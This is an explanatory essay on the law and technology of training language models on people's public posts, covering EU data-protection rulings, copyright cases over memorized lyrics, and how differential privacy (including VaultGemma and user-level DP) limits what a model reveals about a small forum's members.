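Unlike Reddit, the social network Bluesky lets anyone download its posts through an open feed. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, published a collection of about one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. Users objected angrily that nobody had asked them, and the employee soon withdrew the collection and apologised. The employee had not bypassed any access restrictions, so the reaction suggests that many people who post publicly still expect to be asked before their posts are collected in bulk.

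Bluesky later proposed letting users attach a signal to their accounts stating whether they accept uses such as AI training or inclusion in bulk datasets. Users could then decide about AI specifically, which Reddit's all-or-nothing terms do not allow. However, compliance would be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, the file that Reddit accuses Anthropic of ignoring. And a signal on Marta's account would cover only what she writes, not what others write about her.

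Requiring consent from everyone in a conversation would meet Brown and colleagues' objection more fully, but it would exclude many threads. Suppose that 80% of the bakers agree to training, each deciding independently. The chance that everyone in a five-person thread agrees is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer would lose two thirds of such threads. For a thread with ten people, the chance is 11%. The developer would therefore lose a larger share of the long, lively discussions, which probably carry most of the community voice.

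Alternatively, the community could decide as a group. Reddit did something slightly similar when it wrote its policy for licensees, which it says takes into account feedback from "a group of moderators we consulted". Moderators, the volunteers who run subreddits, know their communities well, but consulting some of them on a policy's wording gives a community much less control than letting a subreddit refuse.

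A vote on the bakers' forum would be a real decision, but it would raise problems that individual consent does not. Oskar wrote a fifth of the posts and would have one vote in 1,000. If 700 members voted yes, they would be agreeing on behalf of Marta, who might have the most to lose. The forum could reasonably vote on whether anyone may train on the archive, and then let each member withdraw their own posts and any quotations of them. Marta's ex-husband never joined, so he would have no vote and no posts to withdraw.

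## Meta's use of public posts and European law on what a model contains

Reddit can point to terms its users accepted. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told its European users it would train on their public posts unless they objected, without asking for their consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can allow this because consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh.

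### From the 2024 pause to the Cologne ruling

Meta announced its plan in mid-2024, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries. Within days Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company for the whole EU because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators meet, for a common position on AI models.

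In April 2025 Meta said it would start using public posts to train AI on 27 May, about a year later than planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Burger reported for Reuters that Meta would use adults' public posts and their interactions with its AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta can use public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training*, the data included names, profile photos, comments and likes, but not private messages. Users had until 26 May to object through an online form or make their profiles private.

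The Irish regulator let the training proceed. It said Meta had improved its notices, objection form and data filtering, and asked the company to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked.

An objection has the same gaps as a Reddit deletion notice. If Marta objects, the objection does not cover a cousin's public post about Marta's divorce or a model that Meta has already trained.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a state-funded consumer group in North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter about its use of public posts on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The group argued that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. On 14 May, noyb demanded that Meta stop and raised the possibility of a class action. noyb argued that Meta should ask for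 consent, and that text from a small fraction of its users would be enough to learn Europe's languages.

The Cologne Higher Regional Court refused the injunction on 23 May 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, the court found on a preliminary review no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms. The judges accepted that training needs large amounts of data and that nobody can reliably anonymize all of it. They gave weight to the fact that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, and that users could opt out. They also noted that the training data would not contain clear identifiers such as names and email addresses.

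The point about identifiers is the least reassuring because an AI agent in Lermen and colleagues' experiment correctly identified two thirds of the Hacker News users after the researchers had removed the users' names.

Freshfields calls the Cologne court's ruling for Meta convincing, but two findings by the EU's Court of Justice in a 2023 case about Meta's advertising count against it. The Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing data on such a scale when users did not expect it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Facebook posts often mention illnesses, religion and politics. The Cologne court accepted that Meta's data would include such material but still found for the company.

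The Cologne ruling decided only whether to stop the training at once, and German law allows no further appeal in such urgent proceedings. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it no longer considered the matter urgent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical of Meta even after the Cologne ruling. By late 2026, noyb was opposing a proposal to write the legal ground that Meta relies on into the GDPR.

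### Legitimate interest in three steps

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its answer to the Irish request, appeared on 17 December 2024. It sets out how regulators should assess a company that relies on legitimate interest:

1. The company needs a lawful, precisely stated and real interest. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The company must need the personal data for that purpose. If a model trained without personal data would do, the claim fails.
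3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's.

The developer of a bakers' chatbot would easily pass the first step. The second is harder, because the chatbot could learn to explain sourdough from recipe books. To sound like the forum, it would need the members' posts, but not their phone numbers or the story of Marta's divorce.

The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's view, a sentence about AI in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they expected training, which fits the Korean regulator's treatment of "new service development". Regulators should look at whether the posts were public, what kind of site they came from and whether people know that their data is online.

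People whose data a company uses on this ground have a limited right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, their objection must be based on their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB therefore counts an unconditional opt-out before training as an additional safeguard. It also suggests that developers leave time between collecting and using the data for people to object, and that they let people report cases in which a model repeats their data.

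### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, nobody needs a legal ground to store or run it, and nobody can demand that its owner delete their data from it. The EDPB refused to treat all models as anonymous, saying personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and regulators have to judge each case.

Two likelihoods must be insignificant: that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both must be insignificant for "any data subject", meaning every person in the data. If pᵢ is the probability of obtaining person i's data by either route, the requirement is roughly

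$$\max_i \; p_i \approx 0.$$

A low average is therefore not enough. A model that protects 999 bakers and recites Marta's phone number is not anonymous.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. They also have to consider who can use the model, because one open only to a company's staff needs less testing than one on the open internet. Meta said it would use the European posts to train Llama, a family of models whose weights it had been publishing, and it cannot control attempts to extract data from published weights.

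The EDPB rules out anonymity for some models without testing them, such as a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic that person. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained only on Oskar's posts to write like him would contain personal data even if it never copied a sentence. An adapter for the whole forum would have to be tested for anonymity.

### What follows from unlawful training

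If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, order it to delete part or all of the training data or, if proportionate, order it to delete the model. The effect on later use depends on what the model retains:

- If personal data remains in the model and the same company runs it, the regulator decides case by case. The unlawful start counts against the company when it claims a legitimate interest in running the model.
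- If another company runs it, that company should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, its later use is lawful as far as the GDPR is concerned, however the training began.

The last rule rewards developers who can prove anonymity, but it could also tempt them to collect data first and anonymize afterwards. They would still risk a penalty for the training.

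### Hamburg's view that a model stores no personal data

Five months earlier, in July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model never stores personal data, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. On this view, a company would not break the law by running a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully.

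A model splits the invented name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how likely one token is to follow another. Unlike a library card number, a token such as "ller" does not identify anyone. The commissioner therefore concludes that the weights lack the link to a particular person that the Court of Justice has required in its rulings on personal data.

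By this argument, a text file wouldn't contain personal data either, because it stores Mia Müller's name as numbers for separate letters, and "M" refers to nobody. The question is whether the name can be recovered from all the numbers together, and for memorized text it can. The commissioner rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores all the training data. But the EDPB's test concerns each person's data, and the opening words of a memorized post can work as a key to the rest of it.

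The Hamburg paper is stronger on evidence. The commissioner points out that a model can produce true details by coincidence, which Luo and colleagues later confirmed for email addresses. The commissioner also notes that outsiders usually cannot check an output against the training data, although Marta could recognise her own phone number without it. The paper's view is that extraction may not count as a reasonably likely means because it is so laborious and possibly illegal in Germany. That was already doubtful in 2024, since Nasr and colleagues had extracted more than 10,000 texts from ChatGPT for $200.

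Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial, though Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The EDPB's position carries more weight because national regulators are supposed to follow its opinions closely. Hamburg's criticism of Meta is consistent with its paper, in which the commissioner insists that training itself must comply with the GDPR.

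### Measurements that could meet the test

The EDPB lists attacks that a developer should test against, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat training data. Each measurement in the earlier sections covers part of what a regulator would want to know.

| Question | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model repeat people's posts? | 50-token test, before and after chat training, counting close matches | Misses short texts such as sign-offs |
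| Does it disclose personal details? | Prompts for details in the training data and for held-back ones | Covers only the prompts tried |
| Can someone tell whose writing was used? | User and membership inference at low false-alarm rates | Later tests may be stronger |

The number of attempts also matters. If a model gives Marta's number once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 32 attempts would miss it 99.7% of the time, while someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting it. A developer can avoid this problem by using the model's token probabilities, instead of sampling, to calculate the probability that it gives the number. The EDPB does not say how small that probability must be to count as insignificant.

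The EDPB warns that a successful defence proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If a developer's documents do not let the regulator confirm that the measures work, the regulator can treat that as a breach in itself. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof here, whereas in a dispute over membership Marta has to show that a developer used her posts.

A model fine-tuned on a small group would struggle to qualify as anonymous under European law, given how well Kandpal and colleagues' test detected Enron staff in the training data. It is easier to argue that a model pretrained on the whole web is anonymous for most people, but harder for those whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

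### Style and expression in copyright

Copyright law draws a similar line between a community's voice and a member's words. It protects the particular way an author expresses something, but not ideas, facts or a general style. Anyone may write in the style of the bakers' forum or of Oskar, but copying one of Oskar's long posts without permission can infringe his copyright.

Two courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT output the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorization was itself a reproduction, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics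 and ruled out coincidence because of their length and complexity, much as Cooper and colleagues would advise.

OpenAI relied on an exception in German copyright law that lets people copy works for text and data mining. The court held that this exception does not cover memorization, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages. The court accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further copying. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that this may require output filters, licences or retraining.

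According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing garbled versions of lyrics to them.

The High Court in London reached the opposite result on 4 November, in Getty Images v. Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy. She found that training on the photographs had changed the model's weights but that the weights did not store the photographs, so the claim failed.

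The two decisions conflict less than the results suggest. GEMA proved that the models output nine particular texts, while Getty did not rest its case on particular photographs stored in the weights. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do better than Getty. The Munich reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Hamburg's because, although the legal questions differ, weights that can contain a song's lyrics can also contain a person's address.

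Neither ruling is final. According to the law firm MME (2026), OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. HLC lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy without storing the works.

### How far this carries over to short posts

Most forum posts are less original than song lyrics, which are short but carefully written. EU copyright protects a text only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. In the 2009 Infopaq case, the Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could qualify. Marta's 60-token post about her divorce probably would too, and her eight-word sign-off might, but "haha me too" would not.

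Copyright does not protect the details that endanger people most. Nobody owns a phone number or a diagnosis, because these are facts, and a model may paraphrase Marta's story closely enough to identify her without copying any of her expression. Data protection law covers all of these cases. It may even cover a model that imitates one person's style, which copyright does not protect.

Enforcement is also harder for forum members. GEMA had nine well-known songs, a licensing business to protect and a legal department. A baker would have to show that a model contains one post, pay a lawyer, and deal with any licence that the forum's terms gave the developer.

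### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to settle the argument about legitimate interest by law, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Parliament expects to agree on its own in February 2027, and the two can negotiate a final text only after that. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps as far apart. The existing GDPR therefore still applied in early December 2026. Only the separate half of the package, which postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act, had become law.

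The Council's new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the weighing of interests and the right to object would remain. The group noyb is much more critical in *AI* (2026), saying that the law would presume the companies' interest to be stronger, even for posts written decades ago and for people who were never customers. Schrems called it "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans".

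Cornelißen's reading is closer to the text, since the ground that Article 88bis refers to includes the balancing test. But noyb has reason to worry, because a court that reads "may process" in a new law about AI will probably find it harder to rule against a developer. Noyb is also right that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb says that it passed with Germany's support. Both could be partly right, because the German objections reported in the press concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

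White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. But the Council's new Article 25a would have a similar effect for some datasets, because pseudonymized data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A company that received RedditPersona's comments with hashed usernames might try to rely on this article. That argument should fail, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence and find the author.

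Sensitive data could remain in training data only if the developer had not set out to collect it. A developer who found such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An output filter would therefore be an acceptable remedy for a model that has already memorized Marta's medical history. However, Ippolito and colleagues found that a filter for exact matches lets through copies with a word or two changed.

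## VaultGemma and training with differential privacy

A developer can deduplicate a forum's archive, cap each member's posts and filter the model's output, but can test these measures only against known attacks. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one unit of training data can change the model, and the limit holds whatever method an attacker uses. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

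### What ε and δ limit

Training involves chance, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Call the training procedure A, the dataset D, and the same dataset with one unit added or removed D′. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

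$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget, ε, sets how far apart the two probabilities can be. A smaller ε is stricter, and ε = 2 allows a factor of about 7.4. Suppose one of Marta's posts contains her phone number, and a model trained without that post would give the number to a particular person with a probability of one in a million. Training on the post can raise this to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The limit also covers whatever people later do with the model, such as prompting it a million times or fine-tuning it on other data, because none of that uses her post again.

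δ allows for a small chance that the factor fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people. Otherwise the definition permits absurd results. A program that published each of 300 members' complete archives with a probability of 1/300 would satisfy it with δ = 1/300, and would expose one member on average.

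The definition compares the same two cases as the counterfactual test. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out the exact connection. If δ is zero and the performance measure runs from 0 to 1, the counterfactual memorization of a text x cannot exceed

$$|\mathrm{mem}(x)| \le \tanh(\varepsilon/2) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

They prove this for swapping one text for another, and the same expression holds for leaving a text out. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 0.05, so no single text can have much effect. At ε = 2 the cap is 0.76, which would not rule out even the memorization score of 0.65 that Zhang and colleagues measured for an odd announcement in capital letters.

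The guarantee protects far better against long copied passages than against membership inference, because it limits how much training can multiply a probability, and the probability of producing a long passage is tiny to begin with. If a model that never saw Marta's 60-token post would produce it once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, 7.4 times that probability is still negligible, and the only remaining risk is δ. A membership inference test with a 1% false-alarm rate, however, can catch up to 7.4% of the training texts at ε = 2 without breaking the guarantee.

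### Clipping, noise and the running total

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, set out its steps, which the developer repeats many times:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
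3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, and divide by the batch size B.
5. Change the weights by a small multiple of the result, and add the cost of the step to a running total of the privacy spent.

The noisy average in step 4 is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

where the last term is bell-curve noise, drawn separately for every weight, with a standard deviation of σC.

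Suppose a model has a single weight and a clipping limit of 1. Three ordinary posts would change the weight by 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and an unusual post by Marta would change it by 6. Clipping cuts her change to 1, so the sum is 1.4 with her post and 0.4 without it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, both cases often produce a noisy sum of about 1, and someone who sees 1.1 cannot tell whether her post was in the batch. Without clipping, the sum would have been 6.4, and the noise could not have hidden her post's effect. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, and it did nothing to stop user inference in tests by Kandpal and colleagues.

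The simplest way to track the total ε is to add up the ε of every step, so 100 steps at 0.02 each give a total of 2. More careful accounting gives a smaller total for the same training, which matters a lot over 100,000 steps.

The amount of noise in the sum does not depend on the batch size, so dividing by a larger batch gives a less noisy average. Developers who train this way therefore use very large batches.

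### What VaultGemma cost

In the technical report *VaultGemma*, the VaultGemma Team (2025) describes training the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles as the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, and the average batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, each. These figures imply that the model saw each sequence about four times. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with one sequence as the privacy unit.

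The team ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and found no copies, even when they allowed up to 10% of the tokens to differ. Every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy copied a detectable amount.

Training with differential privacy reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table shows scores on three standard tests, in which models pick the most likely ending for a short passage (HellaSwag), answer school science questions (ARC-E) and answer trivia questions (TriviaQA).

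| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-E | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 39.1 | 51.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 61.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 47.9 | 51.1 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team describe the model as about level with models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. It did worse on HellaSwag than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between them. The steep fall on trivia is expected, since many trivia answers appear in only a few places, and limiting how much each sequence can influence the model makes rare facts hard to learn.

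The privacy guarantee covers only the data Google used to train VaultGemma. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page advertises "efficient training of custom models that are private by design", which a forum's developer could easily misread as covering the forum's own data. If the developer fine-tuned VaultGemma on the bakers' archive without differential privacy, the bakers would have no guarantee.

### Seven copies, or a hundred posts

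Because the unit is a sequence, the guarantee weakens for anything that occurs in several sequences. A rule called group privacy says by how much. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one unit, then for k units together it is private with

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The VaultGemma Team included some documents in the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and counted each copy as a separate unit of privacy. For a sequence with seven copies, ε is 14 and δ is about 0.00002. Because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, an output that had a one-in-a-million probability without that sequence could become practically certain with it.

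The same rule applies to people. If a member's 100 posts fall in 100 different sequences, the member's ε is 200, which provides no meaningful guarantee. For the member's overall ε to be 2, each post would need an ε of 0.02, and each of Oskar's 2,000 posts would need 0.001.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact privacy loss for DP-SGD. In the settings they tried, it grows almost in proportion to the number of texts per person, so the problem is not just the result of a pessimistic formula. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), acknowledges the limitation and says that a guarantee for whole users would be better where the data clearly maps to users.

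Using the member instead of the post as the privacy unit fixes some cases and doesn't change others. The table assumes a guarantee of ε = 2 for each unit and sums ε over all the units that contain the text.

| Text on the bakers' forum | Posts with it | ε if a post is the unit | Members who posted it | ε if a member is the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doorstop museum joke | 300 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
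| Marta's sign-off | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Marta's divorce post, with 40 quotations | 41 | 82 | 41 | 82 |

A high number lets the model learn what the group shares, such as the joke. Making each member the unit of privacy protects the sign-off, which is one person's habit. It does not protect the divorce post, because 41 people posted it, which makes it mathematically the same as a joke.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, notes that a guarantee for whole users suits secrets that belong to one person but may not stop a secret from leaking when several people have written about it. In principle the unit protected could be the secret itself, as Brown and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on consent. A developer would then have to find every post that mentions Marta's divorce, including those that never use the word "divorce". A developer who could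 do that could delete the posts instead.

### Text that the web repeats

The VaultGemma Team chose their million samples evenly from the training data, so most of them probably occurred only once or twice, and models copy such text least often. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated text, which models copy most often. They gave models the first half of each of 14,460 passages, all 100 tokens long and occurring at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection.

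VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on a similar mixture without differential privacy but has more than twice as many weights, completed 10.9%. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which never covered text that appears in many sequences. Sinha and McKenna had said that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will generally be able to provide it. But it does show that finding zero copies in a million samples is little evidence about repeated text. One passage that VaultGemma completed was a long code that websites include to check a file, which belongs to nobody. The same mechanism would let it complete a post that strangers had copied across the web to humiliate its author.

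Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at". Two of the answers matched real people, one of them an employee of Westminster City Council in London. As they acknowledge, these matches do not show memorization, and lucky guesses are likely because the prompts used very common first names.

Repetition was less dangerous in a controlled experiment on fine-tuning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 training examples, repeating each between one and 50 times. They then prompted the fine-tuned models with the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the answer contained that address or number.

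With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B leaked at least half of the details that occurred ten times, and Gemma 3 1B leaked at least half of those that occurred 50 times. Clipping without noise raised the number of repetitions needed to 50 for Llama and 20 for Gemma 2, but left it at 50 for Gemma 3. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the models leaked any details, even those that occurred 50 times.

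By group privacy, ε = 5 for one copy becomes ε = 250 for 50 copies, so the formal guarantee gave these details essentially no protection, yet the noise still protected them. The guarantee bounds the worst case, and actual leakage is often far lower. However, the results from Noor and colleagues cover only the attacks they tried.

### The Enron emails again

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well a guarantee for single emails protects the people who sent them. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 125M on the Enron data with a version of DP-SGD, at three values of ε, and then ran their user inference test for each sender.

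| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new emails | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| AUROC of the test | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Senders caught at 1% false alarms | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Senders caught at 5% false alarms | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 27.9% |

On average the test became much weaker, but at the strictest threshold it identified six of the 68 senders in the training data (8.8%), up from three. An increase that small could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that the noise helped the most exposed people, whom a guarantee is supposed to protect first. The 8.8% rate is also above the 7.4% that ε = 2 would permit if the guarantee covered whole senders, but here it covered one email at a time.

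The results hardly change between ε = 2 and ε = 32, although the formal guarantee at ε = 32 is practically meaningless because e³² is about 80 trillion. Part of the protection may have come from the private model learning less. The ordinary model passed a loss of 2.67 after a third of one pass over the emails, while the private model needed 50 passes to reach it. Private training took 24 hours, compared with an hour and a half for ordinary training. At ε = 2, the private model's perplexity was about 40% higher than the ordinary model's.

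### One member as the unit

To protect people equally, a developer has to treat all of one person's text as a single unit of privacy. Chua and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

One way to provide differential privacy for each person is to keep at most k texts per person and run DP-SGD with enough noise for the group privacy of k texts. This requires few changes to ordinary DP-SGD, but the developer has to discard data. With Enron emails and no noise, keeping ten emails per sender instead of two lowered the model's perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5. With noise at ε = 1 or 3, five emails worked better than ten, because each extra email per sender required more noise.

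The alternative is to draw random people instead of random texts. At each step the program takes some writing from each person drawn, averages that person's gradients, clips the average and adds noise. Oskar has the same maximum influence on a step as Marta, although he wrote 200 times as much. Over the run the program can still use all his posts, which a cap would not allow. His greeting would become rarer in the output, much as it would under a cap.

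Chua and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter for the smallest GPT-2 on 240,000 emails from about 18,000 senders. Drawing people worked slightly better at every level of ε they tried:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new emails | 33.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

So with 18,000 people and a loose guarantee, the model still predicted emails much worse than one that trained without noise.

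Charles and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and 708,000 articles from 8,759 news sites, treating each news site as a user. Their model had 350 million weights. In every setting, fine-tuning with a guarantee for whole users gave better results than no fine-tuning, and drawing people was usually the better method. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, add that earlier work had used orders of magnitude more noise than the first method needs. They recommend setting that method's limit on texts per person at the median number written.

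The 8,759 sites that counted as users in the news data were too few, so for most of their tests on that data, Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many. They also drew their batches in a simpler way than the theory requires, and they warn against quoting their figures as guarantees for sensitive data. Their results show which method is better and that it can work with hundreds of thousands of people, but not that it works with hundreds.

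### Fluent but less accurate

Perplexity does not measure everything a model loses. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that postdate its original training. They then had it write articles from their titles and used software to check each claim against the real article.

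Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims in the AI articles were correct. This fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, about the same as the 32.9% for the model before fine-tuning. Human judges also found more unsupported claims from the private model in a sample of articles. On science topics, the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the problem.

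VaultGemma had the same weakness. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were right, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 got 39.1%, even though it was released before Wikipedia editors created those articles.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to flatter predictions. Noise spreads the probability of the next token over more candidates, some of them wrong, and the model outputs one of them instead of giving no answer. A private bakers' chatbot would be less likely to repeat Marta's story, but it might give the wrong oven temperature as confidently as the right one.

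Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must occur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained the small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of them, even after seeing a fact 900 times. The dataset was tiny, which makes the noise especially damaging, but a forum's archive is also small.

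### A forum with 300 members

None of these studies tried a guarantee for whole people on a community of a few hundred, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the developer uses every member at every step, with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 for each member, and all the members' gradients point the same way at the full clipped length. Over the whole run, the ratio of the random change in the weights to the useful change is then about

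$$\frac{\text{random change}}{\text{useful change}} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{d}}{N},$$

where d is the number of weights being trained and N the number of members. The number of steps cancels out, so training for longer does not help.

For an adapter with a million weights, the random change is 0.6% as large as the useful one with Stack Overflow's 342,477 users and 11% as large with Enron's 18,000 senders. With 300 members it is 6.7 times as large, and loosening ε to 8 only reduces this to about twice as large. Real members' data would push the weights in different directions, which would make the ratio worse. But much of the random change falls on weights that hardly affect the output, so the model would be damaged less than the ratio suggests.

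The obvious remedy is to train fewer weights. With 10,000 weights, the ratio for 300 members falls to 0.67, though an adapter that small can learn less about how the group writes. Sha and colleagues similarly used private synthetic data to choose which layers of a model to train. At ε = 5, this raised one small model's average accuracy on four language tasks from 65.0% to 67.3%. Gains of that size would not make up for a group having a thousandth as many people as Stack Overflow.

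If a bread forum with 300 members insisted on ε = 2 per member, the model would probably write fluently about bread, perhaps with roughly the right length and tone, and sound much like the model it started from. The forum's shared jokes would disappear first. Differential privacy permits a model to learn those jokes and the community's voice, but in a small group the noise that hides one person also hides most of what the others have in common.

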